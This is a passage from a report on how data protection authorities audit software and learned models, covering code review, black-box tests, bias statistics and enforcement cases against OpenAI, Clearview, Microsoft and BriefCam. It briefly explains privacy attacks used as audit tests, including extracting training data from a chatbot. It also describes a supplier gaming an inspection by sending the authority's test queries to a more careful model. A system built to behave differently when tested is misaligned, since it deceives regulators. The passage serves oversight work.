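The CNIL closed the case on 7 September after the ministry responded. According to *StopCovid* (Ministère des Solidarités et de la Santé, 2020), the June inspections found that the app essentially met the requirements for protecting privacy.

None of these accounts mentions inspectors reading the code. They could have found the first and third faults that way, but they could also have found them by running the app, watching what it sent and comparing this with the ministry's documents. Finding the fault in the privacy policy required no technical work. StopCovid is therefore an example of an authority inspecting an app whose code was public, and citing it as a source code review would be a mistake.

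The CNIL's *Délibération n° 2021-062 du 27 mai 2021* describes its later work on the successor app, TousAntiCovid, and other Covid systems. By then the CNIL had carried out 32 inspections. It had found, for example, that the app's push notifications used personal data that the decree authorising the app did not list. The CNIL does not explain how it discovered this.

The CNIL also advised the ministry on the design of a new function that let users record visits to places such as restaurants by scanning a QR code. In the original design, every user's app regularly sent the list of places they had visited to a central server, which calculated their risk. In the revised design, only people who tested positive sent their list. Everybody else's phone downloaded a public list of risky places and compared it with the places the user had visited. The CNIL could tell which design collected less data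 from a description of the protocol, the rules by which the phones and server exchange data, so it could influence the system before its general release. It would have needed a code review or a test to confirm that the developers had followed the protocol.

### How rare documented reviews are

The Irish Data Protection Commissioner audited Facebook from October to December 2011, with the company's full cooperation and using the office's standard method, according to the official abstract of the Commissioner's *Facebook Ireland Ltd* (2011). The abstract doesn't mention source code, so it doesn't show whether the auditors read any. Facebook had some 800 million users at the time. Reading all the software behind such a service in three months would have been unrealistic, but the auditors could have examined the code for a single function, such as account deletion.

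Public bodies other than data protection authorities can also commission a review. The Bavarian State Criminal Police Office had the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology examine the source code of analysis software from the American company Palantir, and the institute reported in 2023 that it had found no backdoors (hidden ways into the system). That finding concerns security. Software without backdoors can still combine police records unlawfully, and to assess that, a reviewer would have to examine the data and how officers use the system.

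Documented source code reviews by a data protection authority's own staff are harder to find. The published accounts of the French and Hamburg investigations into Street View don't describe one, and neither do those of the StopCovid, Uber, Google location and Foodinho investigations.

Authorities may still read code without mentioning it in the public version of a decision, or settle a point informally after an engineer has shown them a few lines on a screen. But there are good reasons to expect few full reviews. Reviewing gslite, a small program, took three specialists up to two weeks. An authority with a small technical staff would need a strong reason to spend that time if it can prove the violation from a database in a day, or if the controller can't demonstrate compliance anyway. A review is most likely to be worthwhile when the company's account can't be checked in any other way, for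 example when it insists that a program always waits for a human and the logs from the time no longer exist.

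## Testing running systems and learned models

In the invented code above, the city's fraud-scoring program calls the learned model with the line `score = model.score(recipient)`. A reviewer can learn little from that line about why a recipient got a particular score, because the reasons lie mostly in the model's parameters.

Two cities could run identical code and flag different people if one trained its model on randomly chosen files and the other on files that caseworkers had found suspicious.

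A simple model might multiply each of fifteen inputs by one number and add up the results to get a score. An inspector could then see from those numbers that a recent change of address adds more to the score than any other input. This doesn't work with a model that combines hundreds of decision trees, or with a neural network with millions of parameters, so an authority has to study how these models behave.

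### What to ask for besides the code

To run the model itself, the authority should ask for the exact parameter file in use on the date in question and the code that prepares the inputs. The authority needs this code because a model built for monthly income will return meaningless results if it is given yearly income.

The column of the training data that holds the answers deserves the most attention. If "fraud" in the city's data means only that a caseworker opened an inquiry, not that an official established fraud, the model predicts whom caseworkers suspect rather than fraud itself.

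Evaluation records document the tests the developer ran before and after release. If they showed that the program wrongly flagged single parents twice as often as other people, and that the city used it anyway, they would be good evidence of negligence. Without such records, the city will find it hard to demonstrate that its processing is fair.

The authority also needs query access, which lets it submit inputs to the model and receive the outputs, either through a test account or on its own copy.

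In June 2024, the European Data Protection Board published a checklist for audits of this kind, which it had commissioned from Gemma Galdon Clavell, an expert on algorithm audits. The auditor first collects documents about the model and maps the whole system around it. The auditor then looks for points where bias can enter, from the training data to the way staff use the results, and compares outcomes between groups. Authorities don't have to follow the checklist, because it contains its author's views and is not an official position of the Board.

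### Black-box testing

An authority with query access can carry out black-box testing, which means feeding a system inputs and studying its outputs without seeing its code. A paired test is often the most useful form. The tester copies a recipient's record, changes only the nationality and submits both versions. If the score rises from 62 to 74, the change of nationality added 12 points for that person. Repeating this with a few thousand records shows how often nationality changes the score and by how much.

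If a program gives different scores to two cases that differ only in nationality, this paired test shows that nationality affects the score. Past decisions rarely show this as clearly, because people of different nationalities also differ in other ways. Identical scores in a paired test prove much less, because the program may still disadvantage migrants through another field, such as the number of previous addresses.

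Cen and Alur argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that auditors should get at least black-box access. The evidence comes directly from the system, so it is hard to attribute to anything else, and the company doesn't have to reveal its code. The same test still works after the company replaces the model, and the tester can try situations that haven't occurred yet.

Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box tests can't reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. They still think full access to the training process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. This reason applies less to a data protection authority, which usually investigates one system at a time and can legally demand more access.

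A test on the city's live system could stop somebody's payment or fill the caseworkers' queue with fictitious people, so the authority should use a copy with the same parameters and settings. Some models, including most chatbots, can give different answers to the same question, so the tester has to repeat each query many times to distinguish a real difference between two versions from random variation.

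### Traffic capture

Testers can use black-box testing to see what a system returns and traffic capture to see what a device sends out. To capture traffic, the tester connects a phone or browser to the internet through a proxy, a computer in the middle that copies every message. Apps normally encrypt their messages, so the tester also installs a certificate that makes the phone trust the proxy. The proxy can then decrypt each message, record it and pass it on. Some apps reject unfamiliar certificates, so the tester has to modify the app or the phone.

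A capture is strong evidence that a particular item of data went to a particular address at a particular time. If it shows that the city's website sent an advertising company a record of someone's visit to the disability benefits page before that visitor had consented to anything, the authority may need no other evidence.

If a capture shows no such message, the tester may not have triggered it. A capture also covers only what passes through the device, so it would reveal nothing about the city's fraud score, which stays on a server.

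In January 2024, the Board released a free website auditing tool for authorities. An auditor visits a site in the tool as in an ordinary browser, and the tool records the cookies and the connections to other companies. The auditor can then assess each item and generate a report. The Board designed the tool for lawyers as well as technical staff, and website owners can use it to check their own sites. It works only on websites and can't test a learned model.

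### Comparing two groups in the decision logs

From a whole year of decision logs, an authority can also work out whether the program wrongly flagged one group more often than another.

This comparison has a catch. To count wrong flags, the authority must know who was honest, but a city usually investigates only the people its program has flagged. The authority therefore needs cases that the city checked regardless of the score. Suppose that the city checks some recipients at random each year, and that these checks found 2,000 people with nothing to hide. The logs show which of them the program had flagged:

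| Honest recipients | Number checked | Wrongly flagged | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Born abroad | 400 | 48 | 12% |
| Born in the country | 1,600 | 128 | 8% |

The gap is 4 percentage points, but a different random selection would have produced a slightly different gap. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For each group, the authority multiplies the error rate by the share of correct results and divides by the number of people. It then adds the two figures and takes the square root:

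√(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 400 + 0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 1,600) ≈ 0.0176, or 1.76 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from roughly 0.5 to 7.5 points. It doesn't include zero, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

If the city hands over only a quarter of these cases, with the same error rates, the standard error doubles and the interval runs from about −2.9 to 10.9 points. The program may wrongly flag people born abroad far more often than others, or slightly less often.

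Cen and Alur compare such a test to a legal procedure. The test starts from a presumption, usually that there is no difference, and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. The choice of presumption therefore determines which side is disadvantaged by a small sample. With the 500 cases, the authority would fail if it had to prove unequal treatment, but the city would also fail if it had to show that its program is fair, because its data are compatible with a gap of almost 11 points. The accountability principle gives the authority a good reason to ask the city to show this.

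Even a clear gap doesn't show what caused it or that it is unlawful. The authority would have to examine which inputs produced the gap and whether the city can justify using them. It should also decide in advance which groups to compare, because if it tries twenty comparisons on a fair program, it should expect about one to look suspicious by chance.

Logs also contain only what developers chose to record. If the city's program stores the final score without the inputs, the authority can measure the gap but can't recalculate anyone's score.

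### How poor data can mislead an auditor

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much the reliability of such comparisons depends on the data an auditor receives. They trained models on two American datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and its model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and its model predicts who has public health insurance.

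The researchers set aside 30% of each dataset for the audit, which looked for differences between racial groups. They repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. They calculated a 95% interval from the complete audit data as a reference, then degraded the data in several ways and counted how many of the new estimates still fell inside that interval.

They did this for three levels of access. Some auditors received only totals for each group, others received individual records and the model's predictions, and others received the records but had no access to the model, so they had to train an imitation of it.

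| What the auditor received | Estimates inside the reference interval |
| --- | --- |
| 30% of the audit records, with predictions | 68% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group, with predictions | 72% |
| The same incomplete records, without predictions | 25% |
| Synthetic records from three of the four generators tested | 8% or less |

An estimate outside the interval can still lead to the right conclusion. With complete records and a reasonably large sample, the researchers found serious misinterpretation highly unlikely. It becomes more likely below about 1,000 records. In one comparison, the model disadvantaged Black parolees by 7 percentage points, but over 10% of samples with 1,000 records made it appear to disadvantage white parolees instead. With 500 records, 25% did. The formula from the city example would predict only about 1% and 5%. The difference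 may come from the study's repeated retraining and resampling, which add variation, so an authority testing one fixed model might get more reliable results.

When the auditor had to query the model with records that lacked an important input, a large disparity looked smaller than it was or disappeared. An outsider who doesn't know the full list of inputs can't tell that one is missing, but an authority can demand the list.

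The worst results came from synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones. Organisations like to offer them because they seem to protect privacy. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal every time, however large the real disparity. An authority should therefore refuse synthetic records in place of real ones, and Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR entitles it to the personal data.

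Totals remained reliable after the researchers added random noise to protect individuals, except when the noise was very strong or the samples were small. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only totals, in tables of right and wrong predictions for each group, to examine the Tax Administration's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowance. Zaccour and colleagues note that its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. The institute is not a data protection authority, and the researchers write that those authorities typically choose other forms of investigation.

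The study has its own limits. The researchers created cases of high disparity by moving 95% of the people with a positive prediction into the disadvantaged group, which is probably more extreme than most real systems. They also knew everyone's race and the true outcome, whereas the city may not have recorded its recipients' ethnic origin or whether the people it never investigated were honest.

### When a model itself contains personal data

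A learned model can raise a data protection problem before anyone uses it to make a decision, because it may have memorised parts of its training data. In September 2024 Ireland's authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters and someone may be able to extract it.

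If the city's model contains personal data, the authority can demand it as personal data without having to argue that it is "necessary" information. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to the model itself, but it still applies to the recipients' data that the city feeds into it.

The Board also considers that if a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of using it. If the model still contains personal data, another company that wants to deploy it should first check whether the developer obtained the data lawfully.

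The Board considers a model anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood is insignificant that somebody could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers all means that the controller or anybody else is reasonably likely to use, taking account of cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs to withstand more methods of extraction than one that only a few employees can use. Some models can't meet this standard, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

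Authorities have to decide case by case, and the Board lists evidence they can examine:

- how the developer chose its sources and removed unnecessary personal data before training;
- whether the training method limits memorisation, for example through differential privacy, which adds carefully measured noise;
- internal or external audits, including reports of code reviews;
- impact assessments and any advice from the data protection officer;
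- reports on attacks that the developer tried against its own model, including who ran them, when and with what results.

None of these items settles the question alone. But if the authority can't confirm from the evidence that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has breached its duty of accountability, even if no one has extracted personal data from the model.

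The Opinion is guidance for authorities, not a binding decision about a particular company. Part of the standard may change, because the Board tells authorities to apply its latest guidance on anonymisation and it put new draft guidelines out for consultation until 30 October 2026. According to the compliance vendor Dastra, the draft's criteria are whether anyone could single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives developers a method for determining whether the GDPR covers their model.

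### Attacks as tests

To find out whether a model has memorised personal data, a tester attacks it as a hostile outsider might. An appendix to CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for volunteers to try out new auditing software, explains three kinds of attack:

- Membership inference tries to find out whether a person's record was in the training data. Models are often unusually confident about records they have already processed. The attacker can train several imitation models, some with the record and some without, and check which group the real model resembles.
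- Attribute inference tries to fill in a missing detail. The attacker knows a person's age, sex and postcode, tries one income after another, and notes which one makes the model most confident.
- Model inversion tries to rebuild the data. The attacker gives a face recognition model an image of random noise and asks how likely it is to be a certain person. The attacker then changes the pixels step by step to raise the probability, until a blurred but recognisable face appears.

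An attacker can also try to make a text-generating model repeat training data word for word. Lausson (2026) recalls in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that telling ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" was once enough to make it output such data.

Membership inference can expose sensitive information even though it reveals only whether a person's data was used to train a model. If the city trained its model exclusively on people it had investigated for fraud, a positive result reveals that the city once suspected that person.

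Suppose the authority runs the attack on 1,000 people from the city's training data and on 1,000 similar people who were not in it. If the attack identifies 300 of the first group and 10 of the second as members, the model reveals information about who was in the data. If it identifies 52 and 49, this attack has not shown that the model does so.

The authority can make this comparison only if it knows whose data the city used. The EDPB cites a paper by Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Outsiders normally can't tell how confident the model would have been without the record in question, so they don't know how often the attack gives a false alarm.

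### PANAME

Researchers have published many such attacks, but mostly as experimental code. *PANAME*, the French authority CNIL's announcement of a project to make the attacks easier to use, says that companies would need to do a lot of development work to run this code, and that no common framework for the tests exists. CNIL started the project in June 2025 with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the state's digital regulation unit PEReN and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria.

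The partners released the first version of PANAME on 7 December 2026, after trials with about thirty volunteer companies. Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* describes five steps. The user connects a model, prepares the data and runs the attacks, and the software calculates the risk and writes a report. PANAME can work with queries alone or with access to the model's internals, and it supports several common model types. The partners are planning a scientific challenge and, in early 2027, a workshop.

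The CNIL intends PANAME mainly for organisations that want to test their own models. An inspector could presumably also run it on a model obtained during an investigation, but there is no published case of this yet. Some attacks require imitation models, which take a lot of computing power to train if the original is large. The tests may themselves count as processing personal data, so whoever runs them needs a legal basis and proper security.

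The partners warn that a clean test result can't rule out a leak. In its Opinion, the Board likewise treats a successful test only as evidence that the model resists the attacks tested, and someone may later develop a better attack.

### Gamed tests and rare failures

A company can also set up its system to pass a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A software supplier could likewise recognise the authority's test account and send its queries to a more careful model. More simply, it could correct the model just before the test and change it back afterwards.

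Even a test conducted honestly can miss rare failures. If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 recipients, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen records has about a 90% chance of missing it. The authority would need about 30,000 records for a 95% chance of finding it. Most people would never notice such a fault, but a few recipients could lose their income because of it.

Access to the inside of the system helps with both problems. To detect a substituted model, the authority can run the logged inputs of past decisions through its copy and compare the results with the scores the city recorded at the time. If a thousand old scores match exactly, the copy almost certainly behaves like the model the city used for those cases. The supplier could falsify the logs too, but the authority can check them against the letters and bank payments that recipients received, which the supplier can't alter.

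Reading the code can help reviewers decide where to look for rare failures. Officials often register refugees whose birthday is unknown as born on 1 January. If the code that prepares the inputs treats that date as a sign of a false identity, a random test might include too few of these people to reveal the problem. A reviewer who has noticed the rule can test it in an afternoon with fifty invented refugee records.

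If the city only rents access to the model, the authority needs the supplier's cooperation for most of these checks.

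## Reaching the companies that make the software

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can use its investigative powers on a software vendor only if the vendor is a controller or a processor. OpenAI is a controller when it runs ChatGPT, and Microsoft is a processor when it provides online services to the European Commission. A vendor that only licenses its software may be neither.

A vendor can stop being a controller while still selling the same program. Cegedim Santé, a French company that makes software for doctors' practices, used to receive patient data through that software, and the CNIL fined it €800,000 in September 2024. The CNIL did not order the company to change anything. According to the CNIL's *Données de santé : sanction de 800 000 euros* (2024), Cegedim Santé had been only the software's publisher since July 2024. The doctors' data now went directly to another company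 in the same group, which had become the controller. The CNIL could still fine Cegedim Santé for its past conduct, but it would have to address any order about future conduct to the new controller.

A developer can also be a joint controller with its customer. In 2021 the Lithuanian authority fined a public health centre and the company that built its Covid-19 app. The Court of Justice later held in that case (C-683/21) that a body commissioning an app can be a controller without processing any data itself, if it helped decide why and how the app would use the data. The test is who makes those decisions, so a developer that chooses which data an app collects may be a controller as well.

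Trained models probably bring more vendors under the authorities' powers. A vendor that trains a model on personal data is a controller for the training, even if it only licenses the model afterwards. If personal data remain in the parameters, as Opinion 28/2024 accepts they can, delivering the model to a customer could itself count as processing.

### What Recital 78 asks of producers

Recital 78 of the GDPR says that producers of software "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design their products, and to make sure that controllers and processors can meet their obligations. For the city's fraud-scoring program, this might mean a working deletion routine, a log that shows whether a caseworker opened a file, and a manual that explains every input.

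An authority can't enforce this recital against the producer. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation's articles but don't create duties of their own, and this one provides only for encouragement. Article 25's duty of data protection by design binds only the controller, and the GDPR contains no fine for a producer that ignores the recital.

Under Recital 78, public tenders should also take data protection by design into account, so a city could refuse to buy a program unless the supplier agrees to show the source code to an authority on request. The city would find that agreement much easier to negotiate before signing the contract than during an investigation.

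### Going through the customer

If an authority can't reach the vendor, it can put pressure on the customer. In the city's case it could proceed as follows:

1. The authority orders the city to explain how the program calculates the score.
2. The city demands the explanation from the company that supplied the program.
3. If the company refuses, the authority orders the city to bring its processing into line with the GDPR by a deadline, or to stop using the program.

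The city can use its audit right under Article 28(3)(h) for the second step if the company hosts the program. But that right covers only a processor's own obligations, most of which concern things like security, confidentiality and deletion. A company could let an auditor check all of these obligations and still refuse to explain the score.

Article 28(3)(f) gives the city a good answer to this. It also obliges a processor to help its client with impact assessments, taking into account the information the processor has. Properly assessing the risks of a scoring program requires knowing how it scores people, so the city could argue that the explanation is part of the help the company owes it. If a company only delivered a copy of the software, it has no processor contract with the city, and the city has only the rights in its licence.

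An order to stop using the product puts more pressure on the vendor, which would lose a customer. But a vendor with hundreds of clients may be willing to lose one, and the order also hurts the city, which may have no other way to check thousands of payments. Pressure on a customer can fail even when the customer and the vendor belong to the same group of companies. Foodinho, for example, refused to answer a question from the Garante because the question concerned its Spanish parent.

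### OpenAI: a controller that acquired a lead authority

OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* describes a data breach on 20 March 2023 that let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, which had learned of the breach from the press, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI then blocked Italian users.

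According to the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's later appeal, the Garante requested information from OpenAI on 4 April and 6 October 2023, and OpenAI answered each request in writing after 45 days. On 11 April 2023 the Garante suspended the ban and instead ordered several measures, including a campaign in the Italian media about how ChatGPT used personal data. The court's account of the investigation doesn't mention source code or any test of the model.

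The ban led OpenAI to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people in the EU a form to refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. Such a form affects later training but does not change a model that has already been trained.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It had found that the company trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and broke transparency rules, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It also objected that OpenAI had not notified it of the breach, had no system to check users' ages and had not carried out the media campaign. On the legal basis, the Garante relied on the accountability principle. It did not have to reconstruct the training because, in its view, OpenAI had failed to prove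 that it identified a legal basis before training began.

The court in Rome annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Irish authority had become responsible for the case. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban. On 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in the EU and so became the lead authority. The Garante had sent OpenAI its list of alleged violations less than three weeks earlier. The court accepted that the Garante had started this procedure lawfully, but held that it should have transferred the case to Ireland as soon as the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary.

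The Garante argued that it had kept only the completed violations and had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The Tribunale di Roma found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already adopted a final decision. The Board wrote that the opinion deals "mainly" with continuing violations, and the court took this to mean that it could also cover completed ones. The court added that the Garante's distinction would require an authority to classify each violation before anyone knew which authority was competent.

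This reasoning fits the purpose of having a single lead authority, but it also helps companies from outside the EU, which can open an Irish office much faster than an authority can finish an investigation like this one. Nothing in the judgment suggests that OpenAI set up its subsidiary to escape the Garante, and the timing makes that unlikely.

The court did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so it left open whether the company had a legal basis for training ChatGPT. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the Garante's decision, which contains its own analysis, disappeared from the authority's website after the court suspended the fine in March 2025. The judgment does not affect the emergency ban of 2023, which had already led to the changes in ChatGPT. Any authority can still take such urgent measures in its own country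 under Article 66.

### Clearview AI and DeepSeek: no office in the EU

The GDPR also applies to companies abroad if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Clearview AI has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it. The company sells a face recognition program. It also collects publicly accessible pictures from the internet and runs the database that its customers search (CNIL, 2022). Those customers are mainly American police forces, according to *Quelques photos sur internet suffisent à créer un gabarit biométrique* (Barbey, 2022).

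The CNIL received complaints about Clearview in 2020 and in 2021 ordered it to stop collecting and using data on people in France, as ActuIA's *Clearview AI warned by the CNIL for unlawful processing of private data* reports. Somebody signed for the summons to the hearing on 20 September 2022, but no one appeared for the company.

France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. France's CNIL demanded another €5.2 million in 2023, which brings the total to almost €96 million. Clearview says EU law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. The privacy organisation noyb says the authorities have found no way to enforce their fines and bans. Clearview's assets are in the United States, where courts don't normally collect fines for foreign governments.

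Authorities and campaigners have since tried other approaches. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could then be arrested if they travelled to Europe. In the UK, a tribunal overturned Clearview's £7.5 million fine in 2023 because it thought the case fell outside the regulator's jurisdiction. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back.

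The Swedish authority instead acted against one of Clearview's customers, fining the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. Decisions like this can discourage European police from using the product, but they don't remove anybody's face from the database, and there is no public evidence that Clearview has deleted Europeans' pictures. A lawsuit in Illinois achieved more, because Clearview agreed in a 2022 settlement to stop giving most private companies in the United States access to its database.

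DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, raised the same problem in January 2025. The Garante asked the two companies behind it what data they collected and where they stored them. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante then ordered them to stop processing the data of Italian users. By then people had downloaded the app millions of times, according to the authority's annual review, Garante (2026). In June 2025 the Berlin authority tried to put pressure on the app stores by reporting DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content, because the app sent users' data to China. Apple and Google have offices in the EU, so they can't easily ignore such a report.

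### Microsoft 365: a processor behind a large customer

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions under Regulation (EU) 2018/1725, which largely mirrors the GDPR. In May 2021 it opened an investigation into the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, the package that includes Word, Outlook and Teams. An earlier investigation had found violations in the EU institutions' use of Microsoft products, and the EDPS had signs that some of the most serious concerns remained.

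The EDPS sent its requests for information to the Commission (EDPS, 2024). Microsoft's Irish subsidiary, the processor, later received the preliminary findings, replied in writing and attended a hearing in October 2023. The EDPS's list of these steps includes no request for source code.

Much of the dispute was about which personal data Microsoft collected while people used its products. The contract named categories such as "service generated data", which Microsoft's online services create as they run, but didn't specify what each contained. According to the Commission's own impact assessment, Microsoft published no inventory of these data because the inventory was proprietary and disclosing it would be a security risk.

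Microsoft eventually supplied extracts from the data and descriptions of several kinds of log. The EDPS found this insufficient, since selected extracts don't show what the rest of the data contains. Microsoft also argued that it could not list all the data because its systems generated them automatically. The EDPS thought this suggested that even Microsoft did not fully know what it was processing. The logs recorded hundreds of different user actions, such as previewing a file or moving an e-mail, so they could reveal in great detail what the Commission's staff were doing.

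The EDPS held the Commission responsible for this lack of information. It reasoned that, in principle, a controller should not let processing take place if the processor prevents it from meeting its obligations. If the processor relies on another right, such as intellectual property, the controller must at least check that the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Commission had not shown that it ever asked Microsoft why a non-disclosure agreement would not be enough. This reasoning may be the most useful part of the decision for other authorities, because it would mean that a city could not simply accept its supplier's claim of secrecy.

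In March 2024 the EDPS ordered the Commission to stop the flow of data from its use of Microsoft 365 to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision, the EU's formal recognition that a country protects personal data well enough. The Commission had until 9 December 2024 to do this and to specify in its contract which data Microsoft could use for which purposes. The orders were addressed to the Commission, but they also affected Microsoft, which had complained during the investigation that findings based on outdated facts would needlessly harm its reputation. Both the Commission and Microsoft went to court to have the decision annulled, according to Heise's *Microsoft 365*.

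The Commission also negotiated with Microsoft, and in July 2025 the EDPS closed the case. The Supervisor, Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, lists what had changed:

- The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had given Microsoft binding instructions.
- The contract limited transfers to named countries outside the EU.
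- Microsoft had finished its "EU Data Boundary", a programme to keep customers' data in Europe, although some exceptions remain.
- Microsoft had committed to placing more of the staff and data centres behind the service in the EU.

Wiewiórowski closed the case based on documents from the Commission, and some of the measures were still only planned. The letter does not describe any technical test of whether Microsoft's servers follow the new instructions. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance with data protection* (2025) adds that closing the case does not confirm that the Commission complies with rules outside the investigation.

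Other EU institutions can now use the improved contract. Customers can also change some settings without the vendor's help. The authority itself uses Microsoft 365. According to its privacy notice, EDPS (2026), the European Parliament's IT department, DG ITEC, has switched off the sharing of diagnostic data with Microsoft.

The case shows that pressure on a customer can change even a very large vendor's service. The Commission negotiates Microsoft licences for all the EU institutions, so it had much more influence than a single city would, and the change still took more than four years from the start of the investigation.

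### BriefCam: a function the customer had not requested

BriefCam, an Israeli company, makes software that searches recorded video for a particular vehicle, object or person. On 14 November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that the French police had been using it illegally since 2015, and that it could recognise faces. The interior ministry ordered an internal inquiry, and *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Cornet and Baudry, 2024) presented the results. The CNIL opened its own investigation. It mainly applied the French rules on police data, not the GDPR, but it faced the same difficulty of dealing with a vendor through its customer.

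The CNIL's *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024) records that the authority sent the ministry a questionnaire on 6 December 2023 and received answers more than three months later. Inspectors visited the Paris criminal police on 15 May 2024 and a criminal intelligence unit of the gendarmerie, a military police force, on 21 May. The gendarmerie unit had uninstalled its BriefCam equipment in March, so the inspectors could not examine the program there and had to rely on documents and what staff told them.

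Staff said that BriefCam had added face recognition in a 2022 update, though the ministry had not asked for it. They said they had used it once, during the riots of summer 2023, and thought it worked more like a search for people of similar appearance. But a document that the CNIL received after the visit seemed to confirm that they had used face recognition to look for a person. The CNIL concluded that this use was illegal.

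It is unclear when the function first appeared. In *Utilisation illégale du logiciel Briefcam par la police nationale*, the member of parliament Saintoul cited Disclose's finding that face recognition had been active by default since a version released in 2018. Both dates could be right. The ministry says it runs BriefCam on computers without an internet connection, so the gendarmerie may have installed the newer version years after its release. BriefCam could have settled this with its version history, but the CNIL's decision mentions no request to the company.

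The CNIL gave the ministry two months to prevent the use of face recognition in all software of this kind. It suggested that an administrator could disable the function and the program could automatically alert the ministry if somebody switched it back on. Ideally, the ministry would use a version without the function. The CNIL also ordered the ministry to supply missing impact assessments and declarations of compliance.

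BriefCam had announced such a version on 12 December 2023, six days after the CNIL sent its questionnaire. The timing suggests that publicity in France may have played a part, although the company referred more generally to changing international rules. In June 2025 the ministry told Saintoul that the manufacturer had promised to block the face recognition module in the French version. The gendarmerie had not reinstalled BriefCam, and the state was developing a replacement without face recognition. So the product seems to have changed even though the CNIL's orders bound only the ministry, but somebody would have to check that the block works.

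### Should manufacturers be directly liable?

In 2019 the German data protection authorities proposed extending the duty of data protection by design to manufacturers, importers and sellers, much as product liability law already covers them. The Council's draft of May 2026 would extend the duty only to processors.

The main argument for making manufacturers directly liable is that one faulty product can cause the same violation at thousands of customers. The Microsoft case supports this, because several public bodies were studying much the same product and contract terms. The EDPS noted that German authorities had reached similar conclusions about Microsoft 365 in 2022, and that the Greek and Lithuanian authorities had identified similar problems. It also drew on reports by the Dutch justice ministry. The authorities already had powers over Microsoft as a processor, but many of the duties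 in question, such as specifying the purposes of processing, belonged to its customers. If manufacturers had their own duty, one authority could correct a fault for every customer.

The best argument against holding manufacturers responsible is that they often can't know whether their customers use a product lawfully. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) explains that French investigators may search recorded video with software such as BriefCam's if the magistrate in charge of the case authorises it, but municipal police may not run the same search on their own initiative. BriefCam could not have prevented all such misuse by writing better code. The CNIL inspected eight municipalities and sent formal notices to six, partly because they used video analysis to detect offences such as illegal parking.

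Direct liability could also give customers an excuse to check less carefully what they buy. It would be a heavy burden for small companies, and especially for volunteers who publish free software and may not know who uses it. It would not help against a company like Clearview, which already has all the duties of a controller.

A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. It could cover only what a manufacturer controls, such as the default settings, the documentation and whether a customer can switch a function off. The CNIL observed that some publishers, including BriefCam, seemed to deliver face recognition already switched on. A manufacturer can deliver it switched off without needing to know French criminal procedure.

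Legislators could also extend the power to investigate without extending liability. Italy already does so by letting the Garante request information and documents from third parties. With a similar power, the CNIL could have asked BriefCam directly when it introduced face recognition and which customers had received it, although enforcing the request against a company in Israel might have been difficult.

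## Trade secrets, self-incrimination and other limits

A company that is subject to an authority's powers might still refuse to hand over its source code, most likely by arguing that the code is a trade secret. It might also invoke the right not to incriminate itself, professional secrecy, the protection of its premises or the principle of proportionality. A foreign company might cite a trade agreement. Most of these arguments work better against complainants, competitors and the public than against the authority.

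### Trade secrets

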